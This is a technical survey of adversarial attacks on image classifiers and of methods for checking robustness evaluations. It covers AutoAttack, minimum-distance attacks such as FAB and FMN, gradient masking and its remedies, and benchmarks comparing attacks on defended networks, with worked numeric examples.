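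The single attack by Xie and colleagues came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's robust accuracy on all 29 networks and took about 3% as long. Adding targeted Auto-PGD brought robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's, in a quarter of AutoAttack's time. They also combined 17 attacks against the ten CIFAR-10 networks. The combination lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by only 0.07 to 0.18 points on nine networks but by 0.99 on the tenth.

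*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) returned to the weakness of cross-entropy. This loss depends only on the true class's probability, while evasion depends on whether another class has a higher one. In the paper's example, PGD lowered the true class to 30.25%, but the best wrong class reached only 20.24%, so the attack failed with a loss of 1.196. Another attack left the true class at 34.74% but raised a wrong one to 57.45%, so it succeeded with a lower loss of 1.057. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images on which a CW attack succeeded, although PGD's failed inputs had the higher cross-entropy on average.

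Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), works in stages. It first lowers the true class's probability p_y. In each later stage n, as long as the attack has not succeeded, it maximises

(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p₍ₙ₎)

where p_max is the highest wrong probability and p₍ₙ₎ is the nth-highest probability overall. In stage 2, p₍₂₎ is p_max itself, so the denominator is only a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The attack then moves in the same direction as with the probability margin. Stage 3 also takes probability away from the third-ranked class. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is −2, and shifting 0.05 from the third class to the second raises it to −0.75. Stages 4 and 5 do the same to lower-ranked classes. A run of 100 steps goes through all five stages twice, with ten steps in each.

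With 500 steps against four defences on CIFAR-10, SDM's average success rate on a ResNet-34 network was 4.2 points higher than Auto-PGD's but only 1.8 points higher than the CW attack's. Liu and colleagues don't name the loss they used for Auto-PGD, but its results are close to those of PGD with cross-entropy, so much of the larger gap may come from the loss rather than from SDM's stages.

Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 percentage points below AutoAttack's, with 15–20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and that new networks may need different values. They don't compare SDM with the attacks by Melamed and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, so it is unclear which of the three is best.

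### The current standard

AutoAttack remains the standard for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 evaluations of image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it with the RobustBench leaderboard to compare defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, varied attacks and automatic convergence checks. The last reason is overstated because Auto-PGD adapts its step size but stops after a set number of iterations, whether or not it has converged. PGD with restarts is also still used, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls it the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness.

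*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that AutoAttack changes images in ways that are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters for a system that screens its inputs, but not for testing whether an evading input exists within a given bound.

Limited compute is the more common obstacle. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard, which is more than most newer attacks have gained over AutoAttack.

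## Finding the smallest modification that evades

PGD with a fixed bound does not return the smallest change that evades, because it minimizes only the score. In the linear example g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, it moved the input by 1, although slightly more than 0.894 would have been enough. Stopping at the first evading input would not have helped, because the step that crossed the boundary also landed at distance 1. If the score is curved, the path may also cross the boundary far from the boundary point nearest the original input.

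### Repeating the attack at different bounds

The simplest fix is to run the attack at several bounds and record the smallest one at which it succeeds. Bisection needs fewer runs. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attacks, uses bisection to turn fixed-bound attacks into minimum-distance ones. It starts from a bound of 1 for ℓ2 or 1/255 for ℓ∞, then doubles the bound after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one bound that fails and one that succeeds. From there it repeatedly tests the midpoint. Ten runs share 2,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network), so each run has about 100 steps. In the linear example, ten runs would locate the distance of 0.894 to within 0.002.

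Bisection assumes that if the attack fails at one bound, it would fail at every smaller one. This is true of a perfect attack, since every input within a small bound is also within a larger one, but gradient descent can fail at a large bound and succeed at a smaller one. Suppose a single feature starts at 0. Values between 0.9 and 1.1 evade the classifier, as do all values above 3, but there is a bad local minimum at 2. The attack's first step is half the bound, and its later steps are short. With a bound of 8, the first step lands at 4 and evades. With a bound of 4, it lands at 2 and the attack gets stuck. Bisection then searches only between 4 and 8 and returns a distance of more than 3, even though with a bound of 2 the first step would have landed at 1 and evaded.

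In the capped ℓ1 attacks of Shirian and colleagues, Auto-PGD also sometimes succeeded more often in a smaller feasible set. Testing a fixed grid of bounds takes more runs than bisection, but the evaluator still tries smaller bounds after a failure. A success at one bound also counts as a success at every larger bound.

### From distances to a curve

The smallest distances found give a curve of robust accuracy against the distance bound. Suppose a classifier mislabels one of five test inputs without any attack, and the smallest changes found that make it mislabel the other four have sizes 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a bound of 0.2, 60% at 0.4, 40% at 0.7, 20% at 1 and zero from 1.4 onwards.

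PGD has to run again for each distance bound. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy at five bounds on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 100 restarts, PGD took 31,900 seconds for either ℓ∞ or ℓ2, while one run of their FAB attack covered all five bounds in 12,093 seconds with the same number of restarts. PGD would have been faster if it had skipped images that already evaded at a smaller bound.

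The curve can also change which of two networks looks better. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues computed curves for 30 robust networks. At the usual ℓ2 bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network by Wang and colleagues had 70.3% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%. At larger bounds the order reversed, and the area under the curve was slightly larger for Maini's network. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at different ℓ2 bounds, 17 moved by at least five places.

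### Penalty methods

Direct methods include the distance in the search itself. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement of a wrong label with a penalty and minimised

‖δ‖ + λ · loss(x₀ + δ)

while keeping the pixels in range. The loss is low when the network assigns the chosen wrong label. For each weight λ, they solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from earlier gradients. If λ is too small, the label stays the same, and if it is too large, the change is larger than necessary. They therefore searched for the best λ, with a full optimisation for every value they tried.

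Carlini and Wagner's attack has the same structure but penalises the true class's lead in logits, g. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(g(x₀ + δ), −κ)

Further movement no longer improves the second term once the wrong class leads by κ. Setting κ to 0 gives a minimum-distance attack, and a larger κ gives a more confident wrong label.

The linear example shows why c matters. If the input moves a distance s straight towards the boundary, the objective with κ = 0 is s² + c · max(2 − 2.236s, 0). At c = 0.4, the minimum is at s = 0.447, halfway to the boundary. For c ≥ 0.8, the minimum is on the boundary, at s = 0.894. On a network, if c is very large, the distance term has little effect until the label has changed, and the optimiser may then settle on an unnecessarily large change. The attack therefore raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success.

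This search takes a lot of computation. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, ran the attack with nine values of c and 10,000 iterations for each, a total of 90,000 iterations per image.

### Projecting onto an approximate boundary

DeepFool avoids the penalty weight by treating the classifier as linear near the current input. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's logit and the true class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary. It then moves the input to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats until the predicted label changes.

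The curved score g(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 is negative inside an ellipse. At the starting point (2, 1), the score is 4 and the gradient is (4, 8), so DeepFool's first step leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the score is still 0.68. The second step leads to (1.732, 0.509), almost on the boundary. The run approaches a boundary point 0.566 from the start, but the nearest one, at (1.665, 0.554), is only 0.558 away. DeepFool misses it because each step estimates the boundary point nearest to the current input, not to the original.

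FAB corrects this by projecting both the current input and the original onto the same estimated boundary. In the second step of the example, the current input projects to (1.732, 0.509) and the original to (1.668, 0.557), which is very close to the true nearest point. FAB takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on the original's projection is

α = min( ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ_orig‖), α_max )

where δ and δ_orig are the moves from the current and original inputs to their projections. Here the ratio is 0.17, but Croce and Hein capped α at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the average is (1.726, 0.514). The cap keeps the next input near the current one, where the linear estimate is reliable. FAB also lengthens both moves by 5% to help the input cross the boundary.

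Each time FAB finds an evading input, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues, so it can find several at decreasing distances. It ends with a short search along the line between the closest one and the original. If the wrong class leads by 0.2 at the evading input and trails by 0.8 at the original, the search first tries the point a fifth of the way back. Unlike DeepFool, FAB includes the pixel range in its projections instead of clipping afterwards.

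Multiplying all logits by a constant does not affect FAB, because the constant cancels in the estimated distances. With 100 restarts each, FAB reduced ℓ1 robust accuracy to 29.5% and PGD reduced it to 49.5%, averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five bounds. For ℓ∞ the figures were 45.5% and 46.1%. On a subset of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The standard version of FAB needs a gradient for every class, which is slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein recommend targeting only a few of them.

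### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues (2019) start with an input that the classifier already mislabels. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues) describes how their attack first runs a binary search along the line between this input and the original to get close to the decision boundary. It then follows the boundary towards the original. At each step, it computes the move that most reduces the distance to the original while staying on the estimated boundary and within a small radius of the current input.

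Starting from an input that already evades can succeed where gradient descent fails. In the one-feature example g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²) + 0.1, descent from −0.1 moves away from the evading range and never reaches it. Bisecting between −0.1 and the legitimate sample at 3 finds the boundary at about 1.66. With many features, however, the result may depend on the starting input, because the distance to the original can have several local minima along the boundary. Each step also requires solving a small optimisation problem.

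### Adjusting the penalty during the search

Matyasko and Chau keep the penalty but update its weight at every step, so they need only one run. Their primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) changes δ to lower

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + exp(g(x₀ + δ)))

and then adjusts the weights, which always add up to 1. If the input is still correctly classified, λ₂ rises. Once the input evades, λ₂ falls and the distance counts for more. The attack returns the smallest evading change it has met. Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between one player who chooses δ and another who chooses the weights.

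The ℓ1 distance is not differentiable where any coordinate of the change is zero, and the ℓ0 distance has no useful gradient at all. The proximal version, PDPGD, therefore takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a separate operation that reduces the distance. For ℓ1, this operation is soft-thresholding, with a threshold that depends on the weights instead of a distance bound. For ℓ0, it sets small coordinates to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so a threshold of 0.2 turns a change of (0.5, −0.1, 0.03) into (0.5, 0, 0).

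### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack by Pintor and colleagues is PGD with a bound that changes at every step. It builds on the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which shrinks an ℓ2 bound after each success and expands it after each failure. DDN always rescales the modification to the full length of the bound, which works poorly for distances other than ℓ2. FMN projects only when the modification exceeds the bound, and works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

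Each iteration first updates the bound (the ε-step) by one of three rules:

- If no input has evaded so far, ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖ + g(x_{k−1})/‖∇g(x_{k−1})‖_q.
- If the current input does not evade but an earlier one did, ε_k = ε_{k−1}(1 + γ_k).
- If the current input evades, ε_k = min(ε_{k−1}(1 − γ_k), ‖δ*‖), where δ* is the smallest evading change so far.

The first rule treats the score as linear to estimate how much further away the boundary is. The q-norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the score can fall per unit of distance. This norm is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 bound, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ bound and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 bound. The other two rules move the bound back and forth across the boundary.

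The δ-step then updates the change:

δ_k = Π( δ_{k−1} − α_k ∇g(x_{k−1})/‖∇g(x_{k−1})‖₂ )

where Π projects onto the ball of radius ε_k and then clips to the pixel range. Both γ_k and the step size α_k shrink along a cosine curve. Over K iterations,

γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

so γ falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end.

In the one-feature example, FMN can start from 0.1, with a step size of 1 and γ = 0.05. The boundary is at 1.656, so the smallest evading distance is just over 1.556. Both settings barely change in the first six of 1,000 iterations:

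| Iteration | Bound ε | How FMN set it | New input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.468 | linear estimate | 1.100 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 1.489 | linear estimate | 1.589 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 1.557 | linear estimate | 1.657 | −0.0005 |
| 4 | 1.479 | reduced by 5% | 1.579 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1.553 | raised by 5% | 1.653 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 1.631 | raised by 5% | 1.731 | −0.050 |

The first estimate is far too large because the score is almost flat at 0.1, but the step size limits how far the input moves. By the third iteration, the input has just crossed the boundary. As γ shrinks, the later swings become smaller and the distance settles near 1.556. From −0.1, FMN would move left and fail, as plain descent does. FMN can also start from an evading input, after ten bisection steps towards the original.

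Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with other attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with at least 1,000 queries per run. The table gives the median distance for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network and, in brackets, the average number of queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its final distance.

| Distance | FAB | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | – | 8 (497) | – | 8 (48) |
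| ℓ1 | 4.79 (124) | – | 3.75 (674) | – | 3.04 (48) |
| ℓ2 | 0.66 (18) | 0.67 (67) | 0.63 (22) | 0.64 (13) | 0.61 (28) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.033 (50) | – | 0.032 (20) | – | 0.032 (22) |

FMN has a clear advantage for ℓ1 and converges much faster than Brendel's attack for ℓ0. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the attacks perform similarly. The query counts are measured relative to each attack's own final distance, so an attack that settles early on a poor result looks better than it should. They also exclude the queries used for tuning, although the distance for each image is the best of 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points.

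When each attack used one setting for all images, the median ℓ0 distance rose from 8 to 28 for Brendel's attack but only to 11 for FMN. Under the same condition, DDN was marginally better than FMN for ℓ2, at 0.66 against 0.67. DDN also found smaller ℓ2 changes than FMN on an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps.

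At fixed bounds, FMN also succeeded at least as often as PGD in all six comparisons on two ImageNet networks. Its largest lead was 9.4 percentage points, for ℓ1. The PGD in this test had a fixed step size, so the result doesn't show that FMN beats Auto-PGD.

### Why every distance is an upper bound

If the search finds an evading input at distance 0.61, the smallest evading distance is at most 0.61, but the search may have missed a closer input. A curve built from such distances can therefore overstate robust accuracy on the tested inputs but never understate it. Only exact verification can show that no closer input exists, and it is too slow for most large networks.

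More queries can only lower the measured curve, provided that the evaluator keeps the best result for each input. Scionis and colleagues therefore stop testing a new defence and reject it if it already looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000. More queries on the new defence can't change that result, but the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, so a better attack might lower it further and reverse the order.

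### How the attacks compare

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 queries per image. Since the true smallest distances are unknown, they took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances form the best known curve for a network, and an attack's optimality measures how close it comes to that curve:

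optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the bound at which the best known curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best known curve up to the same bound. If ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 2, A = 0.75 and A* = 0.6, optimality is 1.05/1.2, or 87.5%. A score of 100% means that no tested attack found a smaller change to any image, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

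The two highest average scores for each distance on CIFAR-10 were:

| Distance | Highest | Second |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | ℓ1-APGD, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

The clearest winner is σ-zero, a gradient attack designed for ℓ0, which also led on ImageNet with 99.8%. PDPGD scored only 39.3% for ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, although it ranked first for ℓ1. FMN scored 90.8% for ℓ2, close behind DDN. Auto-PGD, which was designed for fixed bounds, did as well as the direct methods when Cinà and colleagues combined it with their search over the bound. Bisection can give misleading results on individual inputs, but it evidently works well on average.

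Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise make the step size independent of the gradient's length, and none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. But the choice of software can matter more than the algorithm. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD's optimality was 90.9% with the original code but about 26% with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox used five random starts by default instead of one, so it ran out of queries before trying smaller bounds. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% for ℓ∞ with cross-entropy, while another library scored 97% with the DLR loss.

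Brendel's attack was among the worst in the benchmark, but the tested version found evading inputs for only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even without a distance limit. Evading inputs always exist without a limit, so the implementation or its starting inputs probably caused these failures.

In July 2025, Cinà and colleagues used these results in *Evaluating the Evaluators* to examine how trustworthy robustness tests are. They named σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the most consistent attacks and warned against using library versions without checking them. The paper summarises the earlier benchmark and adds no new comparison of attacks. That benchmark covers only image classifiers, with attacks mostly at default settings, so its ranking may not apply to malware detectors or carefully tuned attacks.

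### Combining minimum-distance attacks

No single attack found the smallest change for every image, so *Adversarial Frontiers* combines several. Scionis and colleagues build each combination by repeatedly giving more queries to the attack that improves average optimality most per extra query. They did this on 17 networks and tested the resulting combinations on 13 others. Their pool includes a new attack, APGD_min, which modifies Auto-PGD so that the distance bound changes during the attack, as in FMN. For ℓ1, APGD_min projects exactly onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range, whereas FMN projects onto the ball and then clips to the pixel range.

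The resulting combinations show how useful each attack still is alongside the others. Of the 12,000 queries per image, σ-zero gets 8,500 for ℓ0, and APGD_min gets 9,000 for ℓ1. FMN gets 1,000 for ℓ∞, 300 each for ℓ0 and ℓ1, and none for ℓ2.

The 12,000-query combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test networks for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at about ten bounds and joined the results with straight lines. These lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve falls below them.

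Comparing the attacks at AutoAttack's usual bounds avoids this problem. For ℓ2, the combination reduced robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average, and it was at least as strong on every test network. For ℓ1, it reduced robust accuracy by 0.6 points more. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000. AutoAttack also used fewer queries at these bounds, averaging at most about 7,000 per image on any test network. It is therefore still a sensible choice for a single ℓ∞ bound, while the combinations are better suited to whole curves and to ℓ2. All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so they may fail on a network with masked gradients.

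### Transfer to other models

The smallest change is less useful when the attacker has only a surrogate for the target. Demontis and colleagues found in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that maximum-confidence inputs transfer better, meaning they evade other models more often.

In the one-feature example, suppose the attacker's surrogate has the constant 0.1 but the target's constant is 0.15, which moves the boundary from 1.656 to about 1.731. The input that FMN found at 1.657 evades the surrogate but scores about 0.05 on the target, so it doesn't evade the target. A maximum-confidence attack from 0.1 with a distance bound of 2 ends at 2.1, where the target's score is −0.28, so it evades both. Part of this advantage comes from moving the input farther, by 2 units instead of FMN's 1.557. To measure how well a classifier resists attacks through a surrogate, a designer should therefore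 test maximum-confidence inputs at several bounds, even if a minimum-distance attack has already measured the distance to the boundary.

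## Telling a robust classifier from a failed attack

An attack can show that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust. It may fail on an input because no evading input exists within the bound, as in the linear example g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 with a bound of 0.85. It may also fail because the search missed an evading input that does exist, as in the one-feature example g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²) + 0.1 with a start at −0.1 and a bound of 2. Both inputs would count equally towards robust accuracy.

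### Masked gradients

A model has masked gradients if its gradients don't help an attack find evading inputs that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause this, deliberately or not, and how an attack can get around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model is not differentiable or because of numerical errors. Suppose a defence rounds a single feature to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and computes the score 0.45 − x from the rounded value. An input at 0.3 is rounded to 0.25 and scores 0.2. The gradient is zero because a small change to the input does not change the rounded value. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) fixes this by keeping the rounding when it computes the score but ignoring it when it computes the gradient, so the gradient becomes −1. Two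 steps of 0.05 bring the input to 0.4, which rounds to 0.5 and scores −0.05.

Models with random components have stochastic gradients, which differ at every evaluation. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT).

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence puts the input through a very long computation, such as an optimisation loop that cleans up the image. If the loop leaves some images unchanged, the attacker can restrict the search to those images and no longer needs the loop's gradient.

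Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

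The paper also lists five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with full access to the model.
- An attack without a distance bound fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds evading inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger bound does not raise the success rate.

The first four signs would be impossible if the gradient attack found an evading input whenever one existed. But a weak attack may show none of the five. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might be incomplete, yet later papers treated the absence of these signs as proof that their defences did not mask gradients.

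*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a network, as a counterexample. The method's inventors had reported none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. On 100 ImageNet classes with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, ten-step PGD left a network without noise with 50.9% robust accuracy and one with noise in its weights with 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, about six points below that of the network without noise.

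### Six indicators

*Indicators of Attack Failure* replaces such checklists with measurements that a program can take during the attack. Pintor and colleagues define six failures, each with an indicator and a remedy:

| Failure | The indicator fires if | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more at nearby points | EoT, over the model's randomness or nearby points |
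| Implementation error | The attack returns a failed input but passed through an evading one | Return the best point |
| No convergence | The last ten steps contribute 1% or more of the total fall in the loss | More steps or longer ones |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The result evades the attacker's surrogate but not the target | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unreachable misclassification | An attack without a distance bound fails | Change the loss |

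Here the attack minimises a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. For the second indicator, the program draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the input and computes

V = min( average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1 )

where L₀ is the loss at the input and Lᵢ the loss at the i-th nearby point. If L₀ is 2 and the nearby losses are all 1.5 or 2.5, V is 0.25 and the indicator fires. Pintor and colleagues measured average values of 0.41 and 1 for two defences with noisy losses and less than 0.04 for the other models. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 would have separated them, but they chose the threshold using the same models on which they then tested the indicator.

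The third failure can occur when a step overshoots, as in the earlier example with the score x² − 0.02, and the attack returns its last point. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans, Foolbox, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

For the fourth indicator, the program tracks the lowest loss so far. If this falls from 2 to 0.5 during the run and 0.03 of that drop comes in the last ten steps, those steps contributed 2% of the improvement and the attack should run for longer.

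Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the first two indicators on about ten inputs before the attack, because a useless gradient would waste the whole run. The evaluator checks the next three after the attack. If none of these indicators is triggered but the attack still fails on some inputs, the evaluator reruns it on about ten inputs without the distance bound and checks the sixth indicator.

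### Seven defences re-examined

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and then applied the remedies. The table gives robust accuracy before and after.

| Defence | Original attack | Main fault | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Saturated outputs, so no usable gradient | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Loss jumps between nearby inputs | 9% |
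| Random input transformations | 32% | Gradient changes at random | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Only ten steps | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | Very short steps along the raw gradient | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Attack ignores the compression | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | No convergence, some runs stuck in the rejection region | 3% |

With 100 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so chance can't explain drops of this size.

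The repairs differed in difficulty. For ensemble diversity, it was enough to increase the number of steps from ten to 100. For defensive distillation, the attack had to optimize the logits instead of the saturated probabilities. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its k largest outputs, so a tiny change to the input can switch units on or off. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 points around the input. Two indicators still fired afterwards, which suggests that even 9% is too high. For JPEG compression, the original attack was DeepFool, run on a network without the compression. The inputs it found barely evaded that network and transferred poorly to the real defence. The repaired attack used BPDA to handle the compression and searched for inputs that would be misclassified with high confidence.

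Auto-PGD alone would have exposed some of these defences but not all. With cross-entropy, it left defensive distillation with 99% robust accuracy and Turning a Weakness into a Strength with 3%. With the DLR loss, the figures were 0% and 68%. An evaluator who ran both versions and kept the lower robust accuracy would have been within three points of the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. The estimates for the other three, k-winners-take-all, random transformations and JPEG compression, would still have been 28%, 12% and 51%.

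No indicator fired on an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, an adversarially trained network with 48%, or a linear SVM that detects Android malware. The SVM, whose gradient is constant, had 58% robust accuracy when the attack could add five objects to an application and 0% when it could add 25.

### When an unbounded attack fails

Without a distance bound, ordinary images of other classes count as evading inputs, so an attack that fails has missed inputs that exist. Athalye and colleagues had already listed such a failure as their third sign of obfuscated gradients when Pintor and colleagues presented unreachable misclassification, which the same test detects, as a newly identified failure.

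Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six published robust networks with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. On five of them, robust accuracy was 47% to 65%, and the sixth indicator fired on two to five of the ten images tested. On the remaining network, by Stutz and colleagues, robust accuracy was 90% and the indicator fired on all ten images. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

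The unbounded failures prove that Auto-PGD gets stuck on these networks, but not that it missed evading inputs within 8/255. In the one-feature example, an unbounded attack from −0.1 moves left forever and fails. With a bound of 1, the attack also fails, but this result is correct because the nearest evading input is about 1.76 away. To show that the published figures were too high, Pintor and colleagues would have needed an attack that evades within the bound, and they did not report one for these six networks. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and gained little over AutoAttack, which suggests that the error is usually small on adversarially trained networks, unless all 17 have the same weakness. The 90% figure is more suspect because the unbounded attack never succeeded.

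A successful unbounded attack does not show that the bounded one works either. If the constant in the one-feature example is −0.1 instead of 0.1 and the attack starts from −0.05, the input must move at least 1.47 left or 1.39 right to evade. With a bound of 1.42, only the evading inputs on the right are within reach, but descent moves left and fails. Without the bound, descent continues left and evades, so the sixth indicator does not detect the bounded attack's failure.

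### Loss curves and steps to failure

An evaluator could also look for warning signs in the path of the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, by training one small network normally and two more on PGD inputs with ℓ∞ bounds of 0.1 and 0.2. Under attack with a bound of 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%, but their average losses during the attack were similar, ending at 0.39 and 0.44.

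Durgule concludes that loss curves separate robust networks poorly. However, the attacks that produced these curves used a bound of 0.1, at which the two networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar curves. The curves don't show how the networks behave at 0.2, but they may still be informative about 0.1.

The gradient alignment result is more useful. Durgule measured the cosine between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network had the less stable gradient but was more robust at the larger bound, so an unstable gradient alone does not prove masking.

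Steps-to-failure, the number of steps before the label changes, separated the three networks best. The ordinary network usually failed at the first step, while many images kept their label through all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. The share of images that never fail is that run's robust accuracy on the images tested. Steps-to-failure also shows how quickly the other images fail, but it can't reveal evading inputs that PGD missed. All these results come from one small architecture, and Durgule did not compare PGD with a stronger attack.

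### Planting an evading input

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the classifier so that an evading input certainly exists within the bound. Around a test image, they sample some points well inside the ball of allowed changes and others on its surface. They then replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to give the inner points one label and the surface points another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every surface point is an evading input for the original image. An attack that can't find any evading input for the altered network is too weak to support a claim that the original network is robust.

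The test must also be hard enough that random sampling succeeds much less often than the attack. Otherwise, passing it is little evidence that the attack works. Moving the new decision boundary closer to the surface points makes the test harder by shrinking the region of inputs that evade the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random sampling.

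Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 defences that stronger attacks had broken or that they themselves broke. The original attacks on 11 of these failed the test because they found the planted inputs less than 95% of the time. In the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted input for only 4% of images because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted input every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

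Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the altered classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be sound. Failing is strong evidence against an evaluation unless the test was made harder than the original problem.

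### Attacks without the target's gradient

Masked gradients don't stop random searches such as Square Attack. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues warn that this check can miss flawed evaluations, because a random search needs many queries and may fail too. An attacker can also compute evading inputs on another network and test whether they also evade the target.

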